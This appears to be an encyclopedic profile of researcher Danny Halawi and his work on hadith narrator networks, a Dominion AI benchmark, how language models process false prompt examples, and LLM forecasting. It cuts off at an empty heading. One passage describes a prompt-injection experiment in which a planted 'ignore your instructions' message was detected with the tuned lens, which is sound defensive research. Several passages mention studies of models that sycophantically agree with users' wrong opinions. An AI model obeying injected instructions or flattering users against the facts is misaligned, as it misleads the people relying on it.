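# Danny Halawi: research at UC Berkeley on how language models process false examples and how well they forecast

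## Halawi's career, co-authors and papers

Danny Halawi is a machine-learning researcher who published from the University of California, Berkeley, mainly in 2023 and 2024. Most of that work concerns language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. This ability lets them answer questions, write code or estimate the chance of an event. In one line of work, Halawi and co-authors looked inside language models to find where false examples in a prompt take effect. In another, they had language models forecast elections, sports results and other events, and compared the forecasts with those of human crowds.

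Little information about Halawi is available beyond the papers. In May 2025, the *Danny Halawi* author page on dblp, a large computer-science bibliography, listed seven distinct works. One is a 2022 study of Islamic history, and the other six, from 2023 onwards, are about machine learning. Their title pages give an affiliation and sometimes an email address, but no degree or job title, so Halawi's position at Berkeley is unknown.

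### Hadith networks and a card game

Halawi's earliest publication is probably *Verifying Source Citations in the Hadith Literature* (2019), an article about mistakes in medieval citations. Hadiths are reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said and did. Each comes with an isnad, a list of the people who passed it down. Historians use these lists to work out when and where a report arose, which only works if the names are right. The article introduced statistical methods for finding and correcting some of the wrong names in a digital collection too large to check by hand. Islamic Law Blog's *Welcome to our May Guest Blogger* (2020) lists a Danny Halawi as a co-author, along with Mairaj Syed, a scholar of religion at UC Davis, and two others, Sadeghi and Saquib. dblp leaves the article out. The evidence that this is the same Halawi is the shared name and co-authors, since Syed and Nazmus Saquib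 also co-wrote the 2022 paper that dblp does include.

That paper, with Choudhry Shuaib as first author, appeared in the journal *Applied Network Science*. It deals with a related gap, which is that nobody knows when most of the people in the isnads lived. The team combined the isnads from a collection of 447,205 hadiths into a single network of 49,309 narrators. The network has 294,303 arrows, each running from a narrator to someone who heard hadiths from that narrator. Death years were available for only 14,149 of the narrators.

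To put the rest in order, the team borrowed trophic level, a measure from ecology. In a food web, grass has level 1, and an animal's level is one above the average level of what it eats. In the hadith network, information replaces energy, and a person's level substitutes for a date. The paper's version finds all the levels at once by solving a system of linear equations. Each narrator's level is an average over that narrator's links, where a source counts as its own level plus one and a recipient as its own level minus one. Suppose A taught both B and C, B also taught C, and all links have equal weight. If A is at 0, B is at 2/3 and C is at 4/3. The scale is continuous, so it can be finer than a count of generations.

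The levels closely followed narrators' birth and death years where these were known. The team manually checked 12 narrators whose levels were far from what their dates suggested. Two of the mismatches were data errors, nine looked very much like data errors, and one had no obvious explanation. Comparing levels with dates is a fair test because the levels were computed without the dates. It is weaker evidence about obscure narrators, who may have fewer links and whose dates nobody can check.

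*Dominion* (Halawi, Sarmasi and colleagues, 2024) proposes the card game of that name as a test for AI. The title page lists Halawi at Berkeley and the three co-authors, Aron Sarmasi, Siena Saltzen and Joshua McCoy, at UC Davis. This second connection to Davis makes it more likely that dblp has attributed the hadith paper to the right person, though it does not show that Halawi studied or worked there. The team posted the paper in May 2024, but the text seems older. It mentions high rates of self-isolation "in the past year" and cites nothing dated later than 2018, which would fit a draft from around 2021.

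In Dominion, players buy cards to build a deck, and each card has its own rule. The ten special cards available to buy change from game to game. They are chosen from about 350, which allows more than 6 × 10^18 possible set-ups, so a program cannot rely on one practiced strategy as it might in a game with fixed rules. The game also takes few resources to study, since a player usually makes fewer than a few hundred decisions. The authors obtained logs of over two million games from a website for playing Dominion, and had prepared 30,000 of them for other researchers.

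They also trained a small neural network to choose which cards to buy. It learned by playing about 7,000 games against itself, which took 45 minutes on one graphics card. Hand-written rules handled the other decisions. The bot won 912 of 1,000 games against Big Money, a simple strategy that mostly buys the most expensive money card it can. It won 575 games, tied 62 and lost 363 against Provincial, the strongest earlier bot.

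That second result is hard to interpret because the paper is unclear about which bot moved first. When Provincial played a copy of itself, the first player won 55% of games and the second won 40%, so if the new bot moved first, most of its lead is just the advantage of the first turn. The new bot also lost 558 games out of 1,000 to a fixed strategy that Provincial beat 994 times. Halawi and colleagues suspected that the bot had never encountered this strategy in training. Their remark that existing methods "can crush existing bots" is too strong for these results, and the abstract's phrase "competitive performance" fits them better.

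### The Berkeley papers

Halawi's work on language models began to appear in 2023. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) studied the stage of a model's computation at which false examples start to worsen its answers. Jean-Stanislas Denain, also at Berkeley, contributed equally with Halawi. An award from the C3.ai Digital Transformation Institute supported Halawi's part, and the code is on GitHub under the account "dannyallover". Halawi also wrote a paper with seven others on the tuned lens, a related tool for reading a model's intermediate predictions.

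Jacob Steinhardt co-wrote four of the seven works, more than any other co-author. He is in Berkeley's statistics department and later co-founded Transluce, a nonprofit lab that builds tools for examining AI systems.

In February 2024, Halawi and three colleagues released *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, which presents a system intended to match the combined forecasts of people on competitive forecasting platforms. Halawi, Fred Zhang and Chen Yueh-Han shared first authorship, Steinhardt was the fourth author, and all four gave Berkeley as their affiliation. Halawi also wrote a 2024 paper with Steinhardt and four others on how hard it is to keep language models safe when customers can train them further.

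Halawi worked with Zhang and Chen again on *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), a public forecasting test that keeps adding new questions. Their co-authors included researchers from the Forecasting Research Institute, among them Philip Tetlock, who is known for studying unusually accurate human forecasters. By then Chen was at New York University, while Halawi and Zhang still listed Berkeley as their affiliation. General web searches turn up no later position for Halawi.

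| First posted or published | Subject | Co-authors | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Dating hadith narrators from a network | Shuaib, Syed, Saquib | *Applied Network Science* |
| March 2023 | The tuned lens | Belrose, Furman, Smith, Ostrovsky, McKinney, Biderman, Steinhardt | Preprint |
| July 2023 | False examples in prompts | Denain, Steinhardt | ICLR 2024 |
| February 2024 | A forecasting system | Zhang, Chen, Steinhardt | NeurIPS 2024 |
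| May 2024 | Dominion as a test for AI | Sarmasi, Saltzen, McCoy | Preprint |
| June 2024 | Safeguarding models that customers can fine-tune | Wei, Wallace, Wang, Haghtalab, Steinhardt | ICML 2024 |
| September 2024 | A forecasting test with new questions | Karger, Bastani, Chen, Jacobs, Zhang, Tetlock | ICLR 2025 |

ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML are the main international conferences in machine learning. Four of the seven works passed review at these conferences, and Halawi is the first author of three of those four.

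Apart from the papers, Halawi's public writing consists of a forum post presenting the forecasting system, written with the co-authors, and technical comments on the social network X. No general statement by Halawi about the risks of AI is on record. The closest is a line in the paper on false examples, where Halawi and colleagues wrote that to understand and reduce harmful behaviour by language models, researchers "should continue to build tools to understand their intermediate computations".

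### Concepts behind the two lines of work

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Developers first train it on a huge, varied collection of text. Fine-tuning is a second, shorter round of training on examples chosen for some purpose, such as well-reasoned forecasts. It changes the model itself, while a prompt, the text a user gives the model to continue, affects only the response to that prompt.

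A language model's training data end at a date called the knowledge cut-off, so researchers can test its forecasting without waiting for future events. They ask the model for a probability on a question whose answer became known only after the cut-off. Karger and colleagues give the example of whether a nuclear weapon would go off in 2023. The answer was final on 1 January 2024, so a model with a cut-off before the end of 2023 would still have to predict it. The test fails if the model gets information about the outcome some other way, a problem called leakage.

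Both forecasting papers grade the answers with the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question it is

(f − o)²,

where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens, because (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and 0.64 if it does not. Someone who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25 on every question, which makes 0.25 the mark of a forecaster with no information. Researchers average the scores over many questions, since one lucky guess proves nothing.

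The square is there for a reason. If the true probability of an event is p, a forecaster who reports f can expect a score of

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term on the right disappears when f equals p, so forecasters do best by reporting exactly what they believe. If an event has a true chance of 0.8, reporting 0.8 gives an expected score of 0.16. Claiming certainty gives a worse expected score of 0.20, even though that forecast will turn out right four times out of five.

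The forecaster cannot change the second term, p(1 − p). The best expected score is 0.25 for a fair coin flip and close to zero for a nearly certain event. An average of 0.16 can therefore come from excellent forecasts of uncertain events or poor forecasts of easy ones. A Brier score is hard to interpret without someone else's score on the same questions, so the forecasting papers always compare the models with people.

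Users often show a model what they want by putting a few worked examples, called demonstrations, into the prompt. Each demonstration pairs an input with its label. In one of the data sets that Halawi and colleagues used to study false demonstrations, the model has to sort objects into plants or vegetables, sports, and animals. A prompt might pair "tomato" and "garlic" with the label for vegetables and end with "beet", leaving the model to supply the label. If tomato and garlic are labeled as sports instead, the demonstrations are false, and the model can either follow the pattern or give the right answer.

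The models in that study process text in a few dozen steps called layers. The model keeps a long list of numbers for each token, and each layer adds to these numbers. After the last layer, a final calculation turns them into probabilities for the next token. Most of a layer's processing handles one token at a time, but its components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. Each head assigns weights to the earlier tokens, and those with the largest weights contribute most to what it copies. At "beet", for instance, a head might put most of its weight on the labels that followed tomato and garlic.

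## Experiments on how models process false examples

*Overthinking the Truth* starts from the conjecture that a language model may be able to produce the right answer to a question and still imitate the wrong answers in its prompt. Halawi and colleagues give the example of an inexperienced programmer who keeps using the wrong name for a function. A model that completes the code may copy the mistake, even if it would otherwise have used the right name. If the conjecture is true, the right answer should appear partway through the model's computation, and the wrong one should then replace it.

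### Prompts with false labels

The experiments used 14 datasets in which a model has to classify short texts, for example by whether a movie review is positive or whether two sentences mean the same thing. They also used a toy dataset called Unnatural, in which the model sorts objects into plants or vegetables, sports, and animals. Prompts contained up to 40 demonstrations. The eleven models tested are now old and small. The team most closely studied GPT-J, which came out in 2021 and has 6 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The largest model, GPT-NeoX, has 20 billion.

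In the main setting, the team permuted the labels so that every example of a class got the same wrong label. Suppose the demonstrations in an Unnatural prompt label plants and vegetables such as onions "sport", sports such as hockey "animal", and animals "plant/vegetable". If the prompt ends with "horse", the correct answer is "animal", but a model that follows the demonstrations answers "plant/vegetable".

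Models often lean toward one label whatever the input, so the team adjusted the scoring to correct for this. In a two-label task, an answer counts as correct if the model gives the right label a higher probability than that label's median probability across the dataset. The difference in accuracy between true and false demonstrations, which the team called the accuracy gap, grew with the number of demonstrations and rose smoothly with the share of false labels.

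### The logit lens and the critical layer

To see what a model would answer at each stage, Halawi and colleagues used the logit lens, a method that a blogger called nostalgebraist published in 2020. Let h_ℓ be the list of numbers the model holds for the last token when it reaches layer ℓ, and let F_ℓ be what that layer adds:

h_{ℓ+1} = h_ℓ + F_ℓ(h_ℓ).

The logit lens skips the remaining layers and applies the final calculation straight away:

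LogitLens(h_ℓ) = LayerNorm[h_ℓ] · W_U.

LayerNorm rescales the list to a standard spread. Multiplying the list by W_U, a table with one column for each token in the vocabulary, then gives every token a score, called a logit. A last step turns the logits into probabilities. In the horse example, this shows which of the three labels has the highest probability after each layer.

In the early layers, accuracy was about the same with true and false demonstrations. It then diverged at what the paper calls the critical layer. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, this happened between layers 13 and 14 on nearly all datasets. After that, accuracy with false demonstrations fell, so a middle layer gave better answers than the last one. Halawi and colleagues named this decline overthinking.

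They then left out the late layers. GPT-J's average accuracy fell by only 1.5 percentage points with correct labels and rose from 37.4% to 47.7% with permuted labels. The gain with permuted labels was small for GPT2-XL and within the margin of error for GPT-NeoX.

The direction of the effect was more consistent than its size. There were 16 tasks, including two toy tasks. Stopping early beat running the whole model on 15 of them for GPT-J, on all 16 for Llama 2 7B, and on 11 to 14 for each of the other nine models. The effect also depended on the prompt's wording. With false labels, accuracy on SST-2, a set of movie reviews, rose and then declined in ten of the 15 prompt formats the team tried.

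The logit lens can detect an answer only once it is in a form that the final calculation can decode. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) studied models that agree with a user's wrong opinion. The logit lens showed the wrong answer emerging after layer 16, but experiments that copied internal states from one run into another showed that the opinion had registered earlier. False demonstrations may likewise affect a model before the critical layer, in a form the lens cannot detect. The early layers' similar accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the model has not yet taken in the false labels.

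### False induction heads

Halawi and colleagues next looked for the model components that copy the false labels. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) had described attention heads that continue repeated patterns. If the text contains A followed by B and then A again, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict B. The Berkeley team proposed a looser version that matches by meaning. At "horse", such a head would attend to other animals in the prompt and copy their labels. It is called a false induction head when those labels are wrong.

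To qualify, a head has to attend to the labels in the demonstrations, favor those that follow inputs of the same class as the question, and make the labels it attends to more likely as answers. The team measured the first two properties with a prefix-matching score:

PM = (attention to same-class labels) − (attention to other labels) / (number of classes − 1).

If a head puts 60% of its attention on labels that follow animals and 10% on labels that follow each of the other two classes, its score is 0.6 − 0.2/2 = 0.5. A head that divides its attention equally among the three classes scores zero. In the three models the team examined, high scores began to appear around the critical layers.

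To check whether that was a coincidence, the team set the outputs of the five GPT-J heads with the highest scores on Unnatural, a toy dataset, to zero and tested the model on the 14 other datasets. The accuracy gap shrank by 38.9% on average, and accuracy with correct demonstrations fell by 1.3 points. Removing five random heads as a control barely reduced the gap. Because the team chose the heads using only the toy dataset, the result also shows that the same heads matter across quite different tasks.

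For the third property, the team applied the logit lens to each head's output separately. The five heads raised the false label's logit by 6.5 more than the correct label's. Across 100 random sets of five heads, the average difference was −0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.41. The calculation first rescales each head's output, so 6.5 is good evidence of which label the heads favor but does not measure how far they move the final answer.

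About three-fifths of the gap remained after the ablation. Other heads explain some of it, because removing 15, 35 or 75 heads on Unnatural helped more than removing five. The ablation method may also explain some of it. If a head's output is normally far from zero, setting it to zero puts the model in a state that never occurs in ordinary use, which can lower accuracy for unrelated reasons. Halawi and colleagues suggested replacing each output with its average instead. Even plain copying rarely depends on so few components. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), removing the five strongest induction heads from various models eliminated between 3.6% and 63.7% of the benefit the models got from repeated text.

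### Is following the labels a mistake?

With permuted labels, "plant/vegetable" is arguably the right answer for the horse. The demonstrations all follow the same rule, and a person who saw 40 of them might well decide that the task was to apply it. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) likewise counted the swapped label as correct in tests that swapped labels such as "hate" and "non-hate". All the models learned to give the swapped label on text-understanding tasks.

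Models do not always learn the rule fully. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct eight demonstrations from SST-2. The model classified 92.5% of reviews correctly when the demonstrations had true labels and 47.4% when the labels were swapped. Its accuracy would have fallen close to zero if it had fully learned the swap, and stayed near 90% if it had ignored it.

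Halawi and colleagues had two replies to the objection. The first was to replace "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B". The middle layers beat chance only with the real words. If the model were just learning new names for the classes, the choice of words should have made no difference. The result shows that the middle layers use the ordinary meaning of the labels, but not that the late layers are wrong to override that meaning when the prompt consistently does so.

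The second reply is stronger. The team also tested random labels and prompts in which half the labels were correct. Neither contains a consistent false rule, yet false labels still did harm, and removing the five heads still helped:

| Labels in the demonstrations | Accuracy gap | Share of GPT-J's gap closed by removing the five heads |
|---|---|---|
| Permuted | 0.28 | 38.9% |
| Random | 0.15 | 31.5% |
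| Half correct | 0.12 | 15.1% |

Some of the gap for random labels may arise only because the model learns from correct demonstrations but not from random ones. That would not explain why stopping early also outperformed the full model with random and half-correct labels, so overthinking involves more than rule-learning. Rule-learning could still account for much of the larger gap with permuted labels.

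In the control for these two settings, removing random heads appeared to widen the gap by 17% to 19% on average, which makes removing the five chosen heads look even more effective. But most of that average comes from one dataset, where the gap more than tripled, and such percentages vary widely when the original gap is small.

### The tuned lens

The logit lens failed on some models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023), which Halawi co-authored, explained why and offered a replacement. The logit lens relies on every layer storing information in the format that the final calculation uses, but the format drifts from layer to layer. In more than half of BLOOM's layers, the lens's top guess for the next token was often the current token. The lens is also biased toward some words. In one GPT-Neo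 model, its average word probabilities differed from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the smallest and largest models compared from another family, Pythia, differed by 0.0068 bits.

The tuned lens adds a correction for each layer:

TunedLens(h_ℓ) = LogitLens(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ).

The matrix A_ℓ translates the layer's format into the final one, and the vector b_ℓ stands in for what the later layers add on average. To find them, the researchers leave the model itself unchanged and run ordinary text through it. They adjust A_ℓ and b_ℓ to make the lens's probabilities q as close as possible to the model's final probabilities p, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

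D(p‖q) = Σ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)],

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. Training a full set of corrections takes less than an hour on a machine with eight graphics cards. It involves no correct answers to the classification tasks, so the lens has little opportunity to learn the tasks itself.

Using the tuned lens, Belrose and colleagues found overthinking in BLOOM and two GPT-Neo models. On SICK, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy with false demonstrations peaked at an early layer and fell to chance by the last. This makes it less likely that overthinking is an artifact of the logit lens, because the tuned lens is trained to match the model's final answer, yet its predictions were still more accurate at earlier layers.

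The team also tried to detect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a model's input. They added a message to some prompts telling Pythia 12B to ignore its instructions and print a particular wrong answer. For every prompt, they recorded how the probability of each possible answer changed from layer to layer. They then trained a standard outlier detector on the records from normal prompts and tested whether it could identify the attacked ones.

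The tuned lens detected attacked prompts perfectly or almost perfectly on five of nine tasks, with AUROC scores between 0.98 and 1.00. AUROC is the chance that a detector rates a random attacked prompt as more suspicious than a random normal one. A simpler method that uses only the middle layer's numbers scored 1.00 on the same five tasks. Of the other four, the simpler method did better on two and the tuned lens was clearly better on only one. All the attacks used the same message with a different wrong answer filled in, so the test provides little evidence about attacks with varied wording.

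Researchers still use both lenses. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) trained tuned lenses for three newer models to trace how the models come to agree with users. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) studied how close each layer is to a readable answer. It used the logit lens because the tuned lens partly predicts what later layers will do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, warns that the logit lens shows correlations and cannot establish causes.

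### Later findings on attention heads

The main challenge to the account of false induction heads came from Steinhardt's own group. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a compact summary of the task, in 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters. They identified induction heads by testing for literal copying on a string of random tokens repeated twice. To find function-vector heads, they gave a model demonstrations with shuffled labels and replaced one head's output with its average from correctly labeled prompts. They scored each head by how much this raised the probability of the right answer.

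The two scores are correlated, so removing heads of one kind can also remove some of the other. Yin and Steinhardt therefore kept the top 2% of function-vector heads when they removed induction heads, and did the reverse in a second test. They also replaced the removed heads' outputs with average outputs instead of zeros. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads reduced it much more. Many function-vector heads had been induction heads earlier in training, but no function-vector heads had become induction heads.

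These tests did not include GPT-J or measure how often a model imitates false labels, so they do not overturn the five-head result. They do cast doubt on calling those heads induction heads, because Halawi and colleagues chose heads that match inputs by meaning, and some of those may be function-vector heads. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) confirmed in three more models that function-vector heads matter more than induction heads for learning from demonstrations. The two models with unusual layer designs depended more on induction heads than the standard one did.

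Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, offered another explanation of what induction heads do. They separated heads that help a model recognize the set of possible labels from heads that help it pick the right one, and found that induction heads mostly belonged to the first group. If so, induction heads promote whatever labels appear in the prompt, which helps when the labels are true and can mislead the model when they are false. This explanation doesn't fully fit the five GPT-J heads, because those clearly favored one label over another.

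*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) reports a case that copying a single false label cannot explain. Liu labeled descriptions of animals with randomly mixed nonsense words such as "foo" and "vex". Four models gave the nonsense words a combined probability of 42% to 67% and gave "dog", the correct answer, less than 0.2%. The models seem to treat the labels in the prompt as a list of permitted answers.

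In another of Liu's experiments, every demonstration had the label "cat" and the correct answer was "dog". Under the logit lens, the middle layers of Llama 3.2 1B ranked "dog" above "cat" almost 100% of the time, but by layer 14 the model never did. This may not show overthinking, because every test item in the main measure was a dog, and a middle layer that always leaned toward "dog" would have scored just as well without recognizing anything. Liu's causal test is better evidence. Liu took the attention outputs of three layers in Pythia 1B from a run with balanced, correct labels and inserted them into the misleading run, which restored 98% of the lost probability. Zeroing the two heads that most strongly promoted the false label did not help, so other parts of the model can apparently promote it too.

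A user's wrong opinion may affect a model differently from a list of false examples. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) tracked models' preferences layer by layer and found that they never formed a strong preference for the correct answer when the prompt contained such an opinion. The conjecture that a model knows the truth but says something else may therefore hold for only some kinds of misleading prompt.

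Recent models still follow false demonstrations. For *When Context Misleads*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 3,500 test items in which the demonstrations apply a false rule from a field such as physics or history. The prompts hint that the rule is, for example, someone's personal theory. This weakens the objection that a model is right to follow the prompt, though a hint is easier to miss than an instruction. Among answers that matched either the facts or the false rule, 55% of GPT-5.6 Sol's were factual, the best result of six leading models, compared with 14% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's.

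The largest Qwen3 model tested gave factual answers 24% of the time, compared with 28% for the smallest, even though it scored higher on a standard test of learning from ordinary demonstrations (72% compared with 45%). Removing the demonstrations raised the share of factual answers by 30 points on average, while removing the statement of the false theory raised it by 8 points. Training on a mixture of applicable and inapplicable rules raised it by about 9 points.

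Li and colleagues also found units in the last few layers of a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters that became more active with false demonstrations and favored the false answer. These units belong to the part of each layer that processes one token at a time, not to the attention heads, so the five-head ablation did not remove them. Resetting 50 of them to their values without the demonstrations moved the model slightly toward the correct answer. The search covered only layers 24 to 35, so earlier layers could also have an influence.

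## Forecasting tests on questions already resolved

Halawi's other main line of work tests how well language models forecast. In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Halawi and colleagues backtested models on questions that had resolved after the models' knowledge cut-offs. For each forecast, they chose a past date and gave the models only news from before it. Steinhardt had already worked on this method for Autocast, a 2022 forecasting test.

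### The questions

The team collected 48,754 questions from five platforms. On Metaculus, Good Judgment Open and INFER, people submit probabilities, which the platform combines into a crowd forecast. Polymarket and Manifold are prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes and the price serves as the crowd's probability. The conference version of the paper gives the total as 50,343, but its counts by platform add up to 48,754.

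Many of the questions were vague, personal or of little interest. The team removed these with the help of GPT-3.5, along with market questions with little trading. That left 5,516 yes-or-no questions: 3,762 for training, 840 for choosing the system's settings (the validation set) and 914 for the final test. The training and validation questions all resolved before 1 June 2023, and the test questions all opened after that date. One sentence in the preprint misprints the year as 2024.

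The newest model in the system, GPT-4-1106-Preview, had a knowledge cut-off of April 2023. To check this, the team asked it about 20 major events from June to September 2023. Every response was either made up or a statement that the model lacked the information. The main text and the table of models both give the April date. An appendix to the conference version gives December 2023, which would ruin the test but is almost certainly another misprint.

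### Choosing the forecast dates

The system forecasts each question on up to five simulated dates. If a question is open for d days, the dates fall

(d − 1)^(k/5) days after it opens, for k = 1, 2, 3, 4, 5.

For a question open for 33 days, d − 1 is 32, and the fifth root of 32 is 2. The forecasts therefore come on days 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. The early dates are close together because questions tend to be most active just after they open. If the event happens on day 10, the team drops days 16 and 32 because the outcome is already known.

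Spacing the five dates evenly between a question's opening and its resolution would give away information about the answer. A question about whether a rocket will launch by the end of the month resolves early only if the rocket launches. If all five dates fell in the first ten days of a 33-day question, that alone would suggest a launch. A model could in principle use this clue, because the prompt includes both the simulated date and the closing date. Under the fixed schedule, there is a forecast on day 8 whether the rocket launches on day 10 or not at all.

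### From search to forecast

GPT-4-1106-Preview first writes search queries using two prompts. With one, it writes them directly, and with the other, it breaks the question into sub-questions. For an election, the direct queries cover polls, while the sub-questions also cover campaign finances and the economy. The system sends the queries to the news services NewsCatcher and Google News and retrieves up to ten English-language articles per query from each.

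GPT-3.5 Turbo, a cheaper model, then rates each article's relevance from 1 to 6, and the system discards anything below 4. To save money, the model gets only the title and the first 250 words. The team checked this shortcut on 169 articles against GPT-4's ratings of the full texts. The shortcut found 73% of the relevant articles, and 65% of the articles it kept were relevant. GPT-3.5 Turbo then summarizes each remaining article in about 100 words, and the 15 most relevant summaries go to the forecasting models.

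The best of the 15 reasoning prompts the team tried has the model restate the question, list reasons for "no" and for "yes", rate their strength, and give an initial probability. The model then considers whether it is over- or underconfident, and how often such events happen, before giving its final answer. The system gets one forecast from each of the three best prompts and three more from a fine-tuned version of GPT-4.

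It combines the six forecasts with a trimmed mean. The usual trimmed mean drops extreme values, but the team instead halved the weight of the forecast farthest from the median and divided the removed weight among the other five. For forecasts of 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.15, 0.18 and 0.60, the plain average is 0.22 and this trimmed mean is 0.18. The choice made almost no difference on the validation questions, where the trimmed mean scored 0.1649 and the plain average 0.1656.

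### Training on forecasts that beat the crowd

Good human forecasters rarely write down their reasoning, so the team had language models produce the training examples. For each training question and date, GPT-4-1106-Preview and Claude 2.1 wrote 16 forecasts with reasons, using different articles and prompts. Of 73,632 forecasts, the team kept only the 13,253 that had a better Brier score than the crowd's and were within 0.15 of the crowd's probability.

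Suppose the crowd gave a probability of 0.60 to an event that then happened. A forecast of 0.70 qualifies for training because it scores 0.09 against the crowd's 0.16, and lower is better. A forecast of 0.90 scores better still, but the team rejected such forecasts because training on them could make the model overconfident. The training example for the 0.70 forecast keeps the model's reasoning but changes the probability to 0.65, halfway between the model and the crowd.

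The team had the budget to fine-tune GPT-4 on only the 6,000 most recent examples. The examples leave out the step-by-step instructions, so the model has to learn for itself how to approach a question. When it forecast whether Israel would openly attack Iran before 2024, it drew up a decision tree without being told to. Because a forecast can beat the crowd on a single question by luck, the selection method probably let in some examples that teach bad reasoning.

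### Results on the test questions

Without news, most of the 14 models the team tested did about as well as answering 0.5 every time, or worse. GPT-4-1106-Preview did best, with a Brier score of 0.208. That is only slightly better than the 0.22 a forecaster would have scored by knowing only how often questions on each platform resolve as "yes".

The full system scored 0.179 and the crowd 0.149, each with a standard error of 0.003. The system closed about half the gap between the best unaided model and the crowd. Its forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 71.5% of cases, and the crowd's in 77.0%. Always answering "no" would have been right for 62% of the questions.

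Halawi and colleagues also tested versions of the system with parts missing:

| Models making the forecasts | News | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-1106-Preview and fine-tuned GPT-4 (full system) | Yes | 0.179 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4 only | Yes | 0.182 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 only | Yes | 0.183 |
| GPT-4-1106-Preview only | Yes | 0.186 |
| GPT-4-1106-Preview only | No | 0.206 |

Most of the improvement came from the news, which lowered GPT-4-1106-Preview's score by 0.020. Adding the fine-tuned model lowered it by a further 0.007. The elaborate prompts helped little by themselves, since the version without news was hardly better than the best unaided model.

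After fine-tuning, the weaker GPT-3.5 did almost as well as GPT-4. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 3/11/24* (2024), a newsletter post about forecasting, took this as a sign that later models might bring only small improvements. The comparison is poor evidence for that because the team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on all 13,253 examples, more than twice as many as it used for GPT-4, and stronger models had written those examples.

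### Calibration and hedging

A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Halawi and colleagues' graphs show good calibration for both the system and the crowd, and worse calibration for the unaided models. The paper also reports a calibration error of 0.42 for the system and 0.38 for the crowd, which would mean that their probabilities were typically off by about 40 percentage points. This seems inconsistent with the graphs. Both figures are close to the square roots of the Brier scores (0.423 and 0.386), so they probably measure the total error of the forecasts, and the graphs are better evidence of calibration.

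A forecaster can be well calibrated without being accurate. Someone who gave every question a 37% chance would be perfectly calibrated if 37% of them resolved as "yes", but could not tell likely events from unlikely ones. The system's main weakness was similar but much milder. It rarely gave very low probabilities, even when the evidence justified them.

One question was whether Kevin McCarthy, the former Speaker of the US House of Representatives, would resign from the House by 30 November 2023. On the last day, the system had articles published that day stating that he had announced nothing. The system gave a 20% chance that he would resign, and the crowd gave 1%. He did not resign by the deadline, so the system scored 0.04 and the crowd 0.0001.

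The team suspected that safety training had taught the models to hedge, but did not test this. In the forum discussion of the paper, a reader suggested that the system had instead failed to account for how little time was left. The team called this a good point and warned against drawing strong conclusions from hand-picked examples. A simple correction that pushes forecasts toward 0 or 1 could counter habitual hedging, but it would not make the model account for the time left.

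### When the system did better than the crowd

People on forecasting platforms can skip questions, so the team asked whether the system could beat the crowd by choosing when to forecast. On the validation questions, it did best relative to the crowd when the crowd was unsure, when the question had opened recently, and when the search found plenty of articles. The team then applied these conditions to the test questions:

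| Forecasts included | System | Crowd | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.179 | 0.149 | 0.146 |
| Crowd's probability between 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.238 | 0.240 | 0.233 |
| First three of the five dates | 0.186 | 0.162 | 0.159 |
| At least five relevant articles | 0.175 | 0.142 | 0.140 |
| All three conditions | 0.240 | 0.247 | 0.237 |

The system scored better than the crowd in two of these settings: when the crowd was unsure, and when all three conditions held, as they did for 22% of forecasts. In the first setting, its lead of 0.002 was smaller than the standard error of either score. Its lead in that setting had been much larger on the validation questions, where it scored 0.199 against the crowd's 0.246. That larger lead was probably mostly chance, since it nearly disappeared on new questions.

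Even the lead of 0.007 under all three conditions is weak evidence. Halawi and colleagues called it significant because it exceeds 1.5 standard errors, but researchers usually require about two. They also warn that their standard errors are probably too small, because they were calculated as if the forecasts were independent, when many are related. Both scores are also close to 0.25, the score for always answering 0.5, so neither the system nor the crowd predicted these questions well, though the system did slightly better.

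A reader in the forum discussion also pointed out that Metaculus and INFER give a forecast more weight the longer it stands, while the paper counts all its dates equally. The authors replied that giving later dates more weight would make the gap between the system and the crowd a bit smaller, but their results suggest it would make the gap larger. The gap was 0.024 on the first three dates and 0.030 overall, so it was presumably wider on the last two.

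A more practical use for the system is to improve the crowd's forecast. The team averaged the two forecasts, giving the crowd's four times as much weight, a ratio they had chosen on the validation questions. If the crowd's probability is 0.50 and the system's is 0.30, the combined forecast is 0.46. The combination improved the crowd's overall score from 0.149 to 0.146. The gain is about one standard error, but it probably reflects information from the news, because combining the crowd with the version that had no news or fine-tuning gave a score of 0.150.

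### Could later information have leaked in?

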